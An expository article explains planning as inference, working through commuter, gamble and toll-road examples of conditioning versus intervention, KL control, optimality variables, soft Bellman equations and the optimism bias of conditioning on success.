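# Planning as Inference: How Far Prediction and Control Are Interchangeable

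## Predicting, planning and conditioning

Planning as inference treats choosing an action as a question about probabilities. A planner chooses actions to bring about a goal, while a predictor estimates what is likely to happen. Researchers who take this approach use a predictor to answer a question such as "given that this goes well, what did the agent do?", and use the answer as a plan. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes and departs from the conventional view that finding the best course of action is a fundamentally different kind of problem from working out probabilities.

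How far prediction and control are interchangeable depends on two questions. The first is whether someone can use a system that only predicts to find actions that reach a goal. The second is whether the choices of a system that only acts are enough to recover a world model, meaning a set of predictions about the system's surroundings.

Whether predicting and planning are the same matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to build powerful systems that only predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, so that training gives it no incentive to steer events. If predicting and planning were the same, such proposals would be much less convincing, since anyone who built a good enough predictor would also have built a planner.

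### States, actions and returns

Suppose a commuter goes to work every morning by either bus or bicycle. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the time, the traffic and the air in the tyres. An *action* is a choice available to the commuter in that state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the front door to the office. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens along the way, in this case 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as cycling one morning in four or always cycling.

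The rest is up to the environment. Its dynamics are deterministic if the state and the action fix the next state, and stochastic if chance also plays a part, as it does with buses. Levine writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product in which policy and dynamics take turns:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

s and a stand for states and actions, and the vertical bar means "given". The π factors are the policy, which the commuter can change at will, while the p factors depend on the roads and the bus company. The *expected return* of a policy is the average total reward over trajectories drawn from this product, using the true p factors.

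A *world model* stands in for the p factors by predicting the next state or observation from the current state and an action. Many writers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that produce actions along with observations among the things called world models. For the commuter, a world model in the narrow sense might be just two probabilities of arriving on time, say 0.4 by bus and 0.8 by bicycle.

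A *planner* is a procedure that takes a world model and a goal and returns actions or a policy. Given those two numbers and the goal of arriving on time, a planner would choose the policy "always cycle", which has an expected return of 0.8 a morning. Sutton and Barto distinguish models from planners in much the same way in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. They also distinguish models that list every possible outcome with its probability from models that produce one sample outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, the first kind would give the probability of every total, and the second would roll the dice.

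Expected return is defined in terms of the real environment because a plan that does well in the model can fail in practice. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes an experiment in which programs learned a model of a maze, planned with it, and found a short path to the goal within 1,000 steps. The experimenters then closed that path and opened a longer one. For a while the programs earned no reward because they were still following plans based on the old maze. In a companion experiment, a shortcut opened while the old route stayed usable, and two of the three programs never found it. Their models didn't contain the shortcut, so more planning made them less likely to explore enough to find it.

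### Conditioning and the behaviour prior

Suppose the commuter has kept a diary for 100 mornings, with these counts:

| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Bicycle | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

To condition on a fact is to discard the cases that do not fit it and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Pick a morning at random, and the probability that the commuter cycled is 25 in 100. Now add the information that the commuter arrived on time. Only 50 mornings remain, the commuter cycled on 20 of them, and the probability rises to 0.4. Bayes' rule reaches the same figure from the rates alone:

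P(bicycle | on time) = P(on time | bicycle) × P(bicycle) / P(on time) = 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.4

The starting figures, 0.25 for the bicycle and 0.75 for the bus, are the *behaviour prior*, the distribution over actions (or over whole trajectories) before conditioning on a goal. In machine learning, it is often the policy that produced the training data. The prior strongly affects the result. The bicycle is twice as likely as the bus to be on time, yet most of the punctual mornings are still bus mornings because the commuter took the bus three times as often. If the commuter had split the mornings evenly, the probability of the bicycle given an on-time arrival would have been two thirds.

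Bayes' rule works because a joint probability can be factored in two ways. The chance that the commuter both cycles and arrives on time is 0.2, which is the policy multiplied by the world model (0.25 × 0.8). It is also the overall chance of punctuality multiplied by the chance that a punctual commuter cycled (0.5 × 0.4). Zhu applies the same identity to learned models. The 0.4 corresponds to an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one state to a later one, and the 0.5 corresponds to a predictor that takes no action as input. Zhu points out that such a predictor averages over whatever behaviour its data contain, which limits its use for planning. The commuter's 0.5 is such an average (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8), so it doesn't show how a change of habit would affect punctuality.

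Conditioning moves a distribution, and it is often useful to know how far. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it). For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) × log₂( new(x) / old(x) )

Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give one in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats. Learning that the commuter was on time moved the probabilities for bicycle and bus from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.08 bits. For a switch to cycling every day, it would be log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. If the commuter had always cycled and then started taking the bus, the divergence would be infinite, because the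 old habit gave the bus zero probability.

### Observing an action and taking it

In the diary the commuter was on time on 80 per cent of cycling mornings, but cycling may not be the cause. Suppose that 40 of the 100 mornings were dry and 60 were wet, that the commuter never cycled in the rain, and that the chance of being on time depended only on the weather, at 0.8 on a dry morning and 0.3 on a wet one. All 25 cycling mornings were then dry, and the commuter was on time on 20 of them. Of the 75 bus mornings, 15 were dry, with 12 punctual arrivals, and 60 were wet, with 18. These counts match the table. But a commuter who now decides to cycle every day, including in the rain, will be on time on 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 of mornings, which is no better than taking the bus every day.

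Seeing the commuter on a bicycle is evidence of dry weather, whereas putting the commuter on a bicycle does nothing to stop the rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(on time | bicycle) is the probability of punctuality for someone who has observed the commuter cycling, and P(on time | do(bicycle)) is the probability if someone intervenes and makes it happen. An intervention overrides the usual causes of the action, so the action no longer carries any information about them. With w for the weather:

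P(on time | bicycle) = Σ P(on time | bicycle, w) × P(w | bicycle) = 0.8

P(on time | do(bicycle)) = Σ P(on time | bicycle, w) × P(w) = 0.5

The two lines differ only in the weight they give to the weather. A planner cannot tell from the diary which one to trust, because the counts would be the same if cycling really helped. Another thousand mornings of the same entries would not change this, but it would help to record the weather as well, or to spend a few months deciding by coin toss whether to cycle.

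The difference between conditioning and intervening can be large enough to reverse a decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a potassium deficiency that Cheryl cannot detect makes her likely both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats a banana and about 0.12 if she does not. Suppose a banana has a value of 1 to her and a migraine has a value of −20. If she calculates expected utility by conditioning, she should abstain, because abstaining scores about −2.4 and eating about −12. Under intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, so eating is better by 1, the value of the banana. Philosophers still argue over one complication, which is that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should no longer think the deficiency is driving her choice, and the two calculations then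 agree.

In machine learning, the problem arises when a predictor trained on someone else's actions starts to produce its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, correctly learns that a prize follows every choice, so P(prize | box 1) = P(prize | box 2) = 1. If the model then picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2, because the model's pick, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

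The error can compound over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a mostly reliable expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others, and had a program imitate the expert. The program was not told which machine was best. When it conditioned on its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it tried more machines, and in all three runs it ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs of twenty rounds are only an illustration, but the mechanism follows from the formulas. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this error in language models. A model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper may guess the name Maxwell at random.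 People who write down an author's name usually know it, so the model's own guess then makes further text about Maxwell more probable.

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. They also agree once the hidden cause is known. In the commuter's diary, for example, the figure for dry mornings is 0.8 for both the bicycle and the bus. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be negligible in many practical domains, where the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden cause. Control theory and reinforcement learning mostly avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the probability model and using them only to select which distribution applies. A world model used for planning must predict the effects of interventions.

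### The two-action example

Even without hidden causes, chance creates difficulties that can be studied in a very small decision problem. An agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise.

The gamble's expected return is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4, and the safe action's is 1. An agent following the behaviour prior chooses each action with probability one half and earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3 on average. A trajectory here is one action followed by one payoff, and only the gamble's payoff is random. Nothing influences both the choice and the gamble's outcome, so the gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 whether someone watches the agent take it or makes the agent take it. A planner that knows these numbers and maximises expected return picks the safe action.

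## Control as inference with optimality variables

A planner can choose between the safe action and the gamble by conditioning on a good outcome, but only if "good outcome" is defined so that reward counts as evidence for it. Levine does this with an artificial yes-or-no variable, the *optimality variable*, whose probability of being "yes" grows exponentially with reward. Conditioning on "yes" in a deterministic environment gives ordinary planning with some randomness added, but in a stochastic environment it can produce a plan worse than choosing at random, as it does in the two-action example. The construction comes from exact results in control theory, which help explain why it works in deterministic environments and can fail in stochastic ones.

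### Kalman's duality

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman pointed out that the standard problems of *filtering* and *optimal control* lead to the same equation. Filtering means estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. Optimal control here means steering a system towards a target while keeping both the squared distance from the target and the squared effort small. Both problems assume linear dynamics, and filtering also assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

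When the state is a single number, each equation fits on one line. Let Σ be the variance of the filter's estimate, and let P be the curvature of the controller's remaining cost, so the best achievable cost from a distance x is ½Px² plus a constant.

dΣ/dt = c² + 2aΣ − (h²/d²) × Σ²

−dP/dt = q + 2aP − (b²/ρ) × P²

The number a describes how fast the state grows or decays by itself. In the filter, random disturbances of strength c add uncertainty, and measurements of strength h with noise d reduce it. In the controller, a weight q on distance adds to the cost, and control of strength b, penalized with weight ρ, reduces it. The minus sign on the second line reverses time, so the controller works backward from the deadline, whereas the filter works forward from its initial uncertainty. Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, quote Kalman's rule for systems with many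 state variables, which is to transpose the matrix that moves the state, swap inputs and outputs, and reverse time.

A program for one problem can therefore solve the other. But the two problems concern different systems, because the places where the controller acts in one become the places where the filter measures in the other. So Kalman's duality doesn't let us derive a plan for a system from a prediction about that same system.

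*Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) remarks that textbooks recorded the duality for its mathematical beauty, and that reinforcement learning researchers later extended it beyond the linear case. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008) argued that Kalman's version was an artefact of the linear setting, because the matrix transpose it uses has no obvious counterpart for general nonlinear functions. Todorov's deeper objection was that Kalman had paired P with the wrong quantity. For probabilities to behave like exponentials of negative costs, P should correspond to 1/Σ, because a Gaussian with variance Σ is proportional to exp(−x²/2Σ), and the curvature of x²/2Σ is 1/Σ. With this pairing the transpose disappears, and the duality extends to many nonlinear systems.

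Kim and Mehta argue instead that the obstacle to generalising Kalman's own duality is the reversal of time, because the control equation runs backward while measurements can only accumulate forward. They describe an extension that deals with this, and they treat Kalman's duality as distinct from results based on the logarithm of a probability. Those results include Todorov's duality, and planning as inference grew out of them.

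### Control at a KL price

Most planning methods start from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as the highest sum of immediate reward and expected next-state value that any available action can achieve. The maximum over actions makes the equation hard to solve because the best action and the values depend on each other. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) found a class of problems in which the maximum has an exact formula.

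In these problems the controller directly chooses the probabilities u(s′ | s) of the next state, instead of choosing from a set of actions. Without control, the system follows its *passive dynamics* p(s′ | s), such as a random walk. At each step the controller incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence D(u ‖ p). (Divergences and logarithms are in nats from here on.) It may not give positive probability to a transition that the passive dynamics rule out, so it cannot jump straight to the goal.

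Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that the controller can bias. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time avoids the cost of heads but adds a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Lowering the probability of heads to 0.27 minimizes the total cost, at about 0.38.

In terms of reward (Todorov writes costs, with the opposite sign), the value of a state is

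V(s) = r(s) + max over u of [ Σ u(s′ | s) V(s′) − D(u ‖ p) ]

Now define z(s) = exp(V(s)), and let G(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′) be the average of z under the passive dynamics. Substituting the definition of the divergence turns the bracket into

log G(s) − D( u ‖ p × z / G )

Only the second term depends on u. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore u(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / G(s), which is the passive dynamics reweighted towards valuable states. The maximum equals log G(s), and taking exponentials of both sides gives

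z(s) = exp(r(s)) × Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so standard methods for linear equations can solve it without a search over actions. Todorov used it to approximate the shortest path lengths from every router to a destination on a map of 190,914 internet routers. Solving it was about five times faster than running an exact algorithm, and rounding the results down to whole numbers gave the correct lengths. Because the equation is linear, an engineer can also build the solution for one goal by adding up solutions for others.

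The same equation appears in prediction. Suppose a hidden state follows the passive dynamics, and at each step a detector outputs 0 with probability exp(r(s)), where the reward r(s) is zero or less. The probability that every reading from now on will be 0 obeys the equation for z. Todorov proved this correspondence in 2008, and the 2009 paper adds that the controlled system follows each trajectory with the same probability that an observer would assign to it after seeing those readings. The detector's output is equivalent to Levine's optimality variable. The correspondence covers only part of control theory, because most control problems do not have the control penalty that leads to this equation.

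Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reached the same solution by treating the whole trajectory at once. They write the total cost as a single divergence between the controlled distribution over trajectories and the passive distribution multiplied by the exponential of minus the state costs. The cost is minimised when the two are equal up to normalisation. The control problem is then an inference problem, so any approximate inference method can be applied to it.

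Researchers tested control as inference on a block-stacking task. Under the passive dynamics, a randomly chosen block stays put or moves to a neighbouring position on a ring. The researchers fixed the first configuration as a tower of four blocks at position 1 and the last as the same tower at position 3, then computed the probability of each move given both configurations. The most probable moves spread the blocks over all four positions and then rebuilt the tower at the goal. The first block was equally likely to go left or right, as the symmetry of the task requires. The plan thus came from a prediction conditioned on success. Exact inference for four blocks on six positions needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximation, worked with four positions but failed to converge with more. A slower approximation found a correct plan in every run.

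Penalizing control by KL divergence can give the quadratic energy penalty that engineers already use. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ acts on a system and the controller adds a push u, the divergence between the distributions with and without the push is u²/2σ². Kappen had earlier solved this continuous case under the name *path integral control*. Todorov considers the KL penalty a less serious restriction than the requirement that the controls and the noise be able to cause the same transitions. This requirement excludes disturbances that the controller's own motors could not produce or cancel.

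### Reward as evidence

In most decision problems the agent chooses an action and the environment decides what follows. *What is value* credits Cooper and Shachter with early methods that replaced reward by an auxiliary random variable in order to turn such problems into inference. Levine gives each time step t its own variable Oₜ, equal to 1 if the step was "optimal", with

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

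The formula gives a valid probability only if no reward is above zero. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory multiplies exponentials, which adds up the rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given that every step was optimal is therefore

p(τ | all O = 1) ∝ p(τ) × exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the behaviour prior and the environment's dynamics. Levine takes the prior to be uniform over actions. This loses no generality, because adding the logarithm of some other prior to the reward has the same effect as using that prior.

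The agent needs a policy conditioned on success from now on. Levine computes it with *backward messages*, which start at the last step and work towards the present. The message β(s, a) is the probability that all remaining steps will be optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and β(s) is its average over the prior:

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

β(s) = Σ prior(a | s) β(s, a)

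Bayes' rule then gives the policy as prior(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s). Taking logarithms, with Q = log β(s, a) and V = log β(s), puts the messages into a form that a reinforcement learning researcher would recognise:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

V(s) = log Σ prior(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is the value of the state itself. If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to only one next state, so the logarithm and exponential cancel and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), as in the ordinary Bellman update. The only difference is that V uses a *soft maximum* over actions instead of the maximum. With a uniform prior over n actions, the soft maximum is at most log n below the true maximum.

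Suppose a driver chooses between a free road and a toll road that costs 1. Each ends in a choice of two lanes. Both lanes of the free road are slow and cost 3. On the toll road, one lane is clear and the other costs 3. The prior gives each option probability one half.

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free road, left lane | −3 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Free road, right lane | −3 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
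| Toll road, clear lane | −1 | 0.368 | 0.76 |
| Toll road, slow lane | −4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Backward messages give the same answer without listing the routes. At the end of the free road, V is −3. At the end of the toll road, V is log(½ × e⁰ + ½ × e⁻³), or about −0.64, a little below the best available value of 0. One step earlier, Q is −3 for the free road and −1.64 for the toll road, so the driver takes the toll road with probability 0.80, the sum of its two rows. The most probable route also has the highest return. In any deterministic problem with a uniform prior, finding the most probable trajectory given success is the same as finding the best plan.

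### Conditioning on luck

When the dynamics are stochastic, the term log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) no longer simplifies. A planner that maximises expected return would use the average of V over next states. This term instead averages exp(V) and then takes the logarithm, so one outcome with a very high value can dominate even if it is unlikely. Levine calls the resulting Q functions optimistic and warns that they encourage risk-seeking behaviour.

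The two-action example shows how large the effect can be. Treat the gamble's payoff as a next state, worth 5 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The messages are

β(gamble) = 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻¹ = 14.84 + 0.33 = 15.17

β(safe) = e¹ = 2.72

With a uniform prior, the probability of the gamble given success is 15.17 / (15.17 + 2.72), or about 0.85. A policy that gambles with this probability earns 0.85 × (−0.4) + 0.15 × 1, or about −0.19, on average. Choosing at random earns 0.3 on average, and always playing safe earns 1.

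These messages exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. The payoffs become 0, −6 and −4, and the messages become 0.102 for the gamble and 0.018 for the safe action. Each is the old message multiplied by e⁻⁵, so their ratio is unchanged and the gamble's probability is still 0.85. The constant does matter when the policy is also conditioned on failure (O = 0). *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* subtracts an upper bound because it uses the policies given both O = 0 and O = 1.

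The answer is correct as inference. An observer who learned only that the optimality variable was 1 should conclude that the agent probably gambled. Because of the exponential, the variable is about 55 times as likely to be 1 after a payoff of 5 as after a payoff of 1, which more than makes up for the one-in-ten chance of winning. But conditioning favours the gamble whenever the prize is above about 3.2, while the gamble's expected return exceeds the safe action's only when the prize is above 19.

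Conditioning also changes the odds of the gamble. Among successful trajectories that include the gamble, the agent wins with probability 14.84 / 15.17, or 0.98, although the true probability is 0.1. Someone who took the conditioned distribution as a forecast would expect an average return of about 4.3 from a policy whose true average is −0.19. This is *optimism about luck*, which treats favourable chance events as if the agent could bring them about.

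In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) describe a similar mistake where the uncertainty comes from another person. Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55 per cent of the time. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, which succeeds with probability 0.55. They criticise a method from earlier work on pursuit and evasion that draws one sample of Bob's choice and conditions Alice's decision on it. Alice then appears to avoid Bob every time, because the calculation lets her react to a choice she cannot see. If she went to the second bar with the method's recommended probability of 0.55, she would avoid him about half the time.

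Planning software can also introduce the optimism. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that two common planning algorithms differ only in how they define success. Both simulate many action sequences and shift towards the ones that do well. The cross-entropy method counts a trajectory as a success if its return passes a threshold, while model-predictive path integral control weights it by the exponential of its return. Each action sequence's score is the average of these weights over its simulated outcomes. If the simulator is stochastic and the weights are exponential, the gamble again scores 15.17 against 2.72.

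Theodorou and Todorov connect KL and path integral control with the older theory of risk-sensitive control, which deliberately averages exponentials of cost to favour or penalise variability. This suits designers who want an agent to seek or avoid risk, but an agent that should maximise expected return needs a different calculation.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by letting success change only the policy. Let q(τ) be a trajectory distribution that the agent could produce by following some policy π under the true dynamics. The method chooses the q(τ) with the smallest divergence from the distribution of trajectories conditioned on success. This is *variational inference*, which approximates a distribution that one cannot compute or use with the closest member of a more convenient family. It is "structured" here because the family keeps the order of states and actions in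 time.

When q and the conditioned distribution appear in the same ratio, the true dynamics appear in both and cancel. What remains is an identity:

log p(all O = 1) = J(π) + D( q ‖ p(τ | all O = 1) )

J(π) = expected sum over time of [ r(s, a) − log( π(a | s) / prior(a | s) ) ]

The left side does not depend on the policy, so making J as large as possible makes the divergence as small as possible. J is the expected return minus a charge for departing from the prior. Working backward from the last step, the best policy satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

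Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ prior(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

with π(a | s) = prior(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The soft maximum over actions is still there, because the agent controls its actions. Over next states there is now a plain average.

In the two-action example, Q for the gamble falls from log 15.17, or about 2.72, to its expected return of −0.4, while Q for the safe action stays at 1. The probability of the gamble becomes e^(−0.4) / (e^(−0.4) + e¹), or about 0.20, and the average return rises to about 0.72. With the original payoffs, the left side of the identity is 2.19 and the best achievable J is 0.53. The agent cannot remove the remaining divergence of 1.66 nats, because no policy can raise the gamble's probability of success.

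Todorov's controller uses the same logarithm of an average exponential and has no such problem. The reason lies in the identity behind the linear Bellman equation:

log Σ p(s′) exp(V(s′)) = max over u of [ Σ u(s′) V(s′) − D(u ‖ p) ]

The right side describes an agent that can change the odds, subject to a KL penalty. In the gamble, the best change raises the probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.98. The average payoff becomes 4.87 and the penalty is 2.15, which leaves the 2.72 that conditioning assigned to the gamble. An agent that could change the odds on those terms would be right to prefer the gamble to the safe action. Todorov's controller can do so because its problem lets it choose transition probabilities subject to a KL penalty, and in the block-stacking task the planner may choose every random move. An agent that can only accept or refuse the gamble cannot change the odds, but conditioning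 values the gamble as if it could.

The two settings coincide if each action leads to exactly one next state and no two actions lead to the same one. Choosing the next state is then the same as choosing the action. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* begins with mazes that meet both conditions, applies Todorov's linear equation to them, and treats stochastic transitions as a separate extension.

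### Entropy and temperature

With a uniform prior over n actions, the penalty for departing from the prior is log n minus the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. Maximising J is therefore the same as maximising expected reward plus policy entropy, an approach called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. Brian Ziebart developed a version in 2010 to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and Levine shows that Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy is equivalent to the calculation with fixed dynamics. Planning methods differ in how much weight they give to entropy and in which entropy they include.

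A *temperature* α sets the weight on the entropy. Dividing every reward by α before taking the exponential is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus α times the entropy. As α approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes, and as α grows, the policy approaches the prior. In the toll-road example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the best route from 0.76 to 0.96.

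In a deterministic problem, then, a low temperature recovers the best plan. In a stochastic one, that holds only if the dynamics stay fixed. For the two-action example the figures are:

| Temperature | Conditioning: probability of gamble | Conditioning: average return | Fixed dynamics: probability of gamble | Fixed dynamics: average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
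| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

At a temperature of 10 the two methods barely differ, because both stay close to the prior. As the temperature falls, the policy with fixed dynamics approaches the safe action and a return of 1, while plain conditioning approaches the gamble. An engineer using plain conditioning who lowered the temperature to get closer to optimal behaviour would therefore make poor returns worse.

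Conditioning on success can make an agent act at random when a fixed choice would work better. If Alice wants to meet Bob, habitually chooses the first bar 55 per cent of the time, and conditions on meeting him, she goes there with probability 0.60. She then meets him 51 per cent of the time, but would meet him 55 per cent of the time if she always went there. Tolpin and Dobkin call this random choice irrational. They also doubt the common defence that soft policies describe approximately optimal agents. A person who eats eggs on some mornings and porridge on others may like variety, and Tolpin and Dobkin would rather express such preferences as probabilities than invent rewards to explain them.

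Engineers have more practical reasons for rewarding randomness. It makes a learning agent try different actions, although the entropy term doesn't specifically direct the agent towards unfamiliar dynamics. Many older algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the states the agent happens to visit, whereas the full maximum-entropy objective, as Levine explains, also leads the agent towards states where it can later act randomly without losing much reward. Todorov found the same preference in KL control, where a state with several routes to the goal is worth more than a state with a single route of the same length.

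The soft policy is random, but in linear problems with quadratic costs, the setting Kalman worked in, its mean is exactly the optimal action. Levine notes that this does not hold in general.

The best-known algorithm built on the soft Bellman equations is *soft actor-critic*, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. One neural network, the critic, learns Q by comparing its estimate with the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Another, the actor, learns a policy that gives more probability to actions with higher Q. The repaired equation needs only an ordinary average of V over next states. The algorithm can estimate that average from transitions sampled from the real environment, so it can learn to act without estimating the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a).

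## Planning as its own type of inference

Levine keeps ordinary inference but adds the constraint that conditioning on success must not change the dynamics. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, asked whether another kind of inference gives the best plan directly. Researchers use "planning as inference" to mean different kinds of inference. Some compute the probability of every action given success, while others look for the single most probable successful trajectory. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that planning is a separate kind of inference, which differs from the familiar ones in one term of a formula.

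### Adding up and maximizing

Conditioning on success weights each trajectory by the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its return. In the two-action example, the weights are 2.72 for the safe action, 14.84 for gambling and winning, and 0.33 for gambling and losing.

*Marginal inference* sums the weights of all trajectories and gives each action its share of the total. This is the ordinary conditioning that gave the gamble a probability of 0.85. *MAP inference* (maximum a posteriori) picks the trajectory with the largest weight, here "gamble and win", as if the agent could choose the outcome as well as the action. *Marginal MAP inference* sums the weights over chance events but maximizes over actions, so it compares a total of 15.17 for the gamble with 2.72 for the safe action. When there are several decisions, it picks the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Planning*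 also sums over chance events, but it maximizes over policies, which can assign different actions to different states. With only one decision, planning and marginal MAP make the same comparison.

The planning literature contains examples of all three familiar types of inference. Hagai Attias used MAP inference in an early paper from 2003, and Levine uses messages to perform marginal inference. SOGBOFA, a program that approximates marginal MAP, was runner-up in the 2018 international competition for planning under uncertainty.

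### One energy term and several entropy terms

Each of these calculations is equivalent to a search over distributions q on trajectories:

score = max over q of [ entropy(q) − energy(q) ]

energy(q) = − average under q of Σ [ log p(s′ | s, a) + r ]

The energy is the same for every type of inference, and it is low when q gives high probability to trajectories that are both likely and rewarding. The entropy term favours distributions that are spread out, and the types of inference differ only in which kinds of spread this term counts.

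Suppose the agent knows the first state. At each time step, let N be the entropy of the next state given the current state and action. Let A be the entropy of the action given the current state, and let B be the entropy of the action for someone who does not know the state. With n actions available, the entropy terms, summed over time steps, are:

| Type of inference | Entropy term | Score in the two-action example |
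|---|---|---|
| Marginal, no prior over actions | N + A | 2.88 |
| Planning | N | 2.72 |
| Marginal MAP | N + A − B | 2.72 |
| MAP | 0 | 2.70 |
| Marginal, uniform prior | N + A − log n | 2.19 |

In the notation of the earlier formulas, the planning term is

H(q) = H(s₁) + Σ H(s′ | s, a)

where H(s₁) allows for an uncertain first state. The formula counts the entropy of next states and leaves out the entropy of actions. To derive it, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues start from marginal inference and put the policy π into the model as an extra factor, to be chosen along with q. The score then contains N + A plus the average of log π(a | s). The best π simply copies q's own action probabilities, which makes that average equal to −A, so the action entropy cancels.

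It makes sense for planning to leave out the action entropy, because the agent takes only one action at a time. Chance events are different, since any of several may happen and all of them should count. Marginal inference rates a state higher for having several good actions, even though the agent can use only one of them. But without the action entropy, planning is no longer conditioning in the ordinary sense, because Bayes' rule needs a prior over actions that is fixed beforehand, and here the optimization chooses it.

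Since the energy is the same in every row, a larger entropy term means a larger score:

MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal (no prior)

Marginal inference with a uniform prior also scores no higher than marginal MAP. So among the familiar types of inference that cannot overestimate what planning achieves, marginal MAP gives the closest estimate. It is also the hardest of them to compute. It is NP-hard even when the variables form a chain, so in practice the known exact methods become extremely slow as the problem grows. Exact planning on the same chain needs only one backward pass and one forward pass.

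With deterministic dynamics, planning, MAP and marginal MAP coincide. An impossible transition has log p(s′ | s, a) = −∞, so q must follow the true dynamics exactly and N is zero. From a known first state, the best policy then passes through a single sequence of states, so an agent loses nothing by choosing all its actions in advance. In the toll-road example, all three methods choose the clear lane and score −1, the return of the best route. Marginal inference scores −0.72 without a prior and −2.11 with a uniform one. It still ranks the routes correctly, and in deterministic problems where every trajectory either succeeds or fails, it also chooses optimally.

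### The risk parameter

In the two-action example, every method in the table prefers the gamble, including exact planning. The reason is that the weights use the exponential of the return. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues control this with a risk parameter λ, which multiplies the rewards before the exponential. Exact planning then maximizes

F = (1/λ) × log( average of exp(λ × return) )

For planning, the energy and entropy terms combine into a formula that is easier to interpret:

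F(q) = average return under q − (1/λ) × Σ average D( q(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) )

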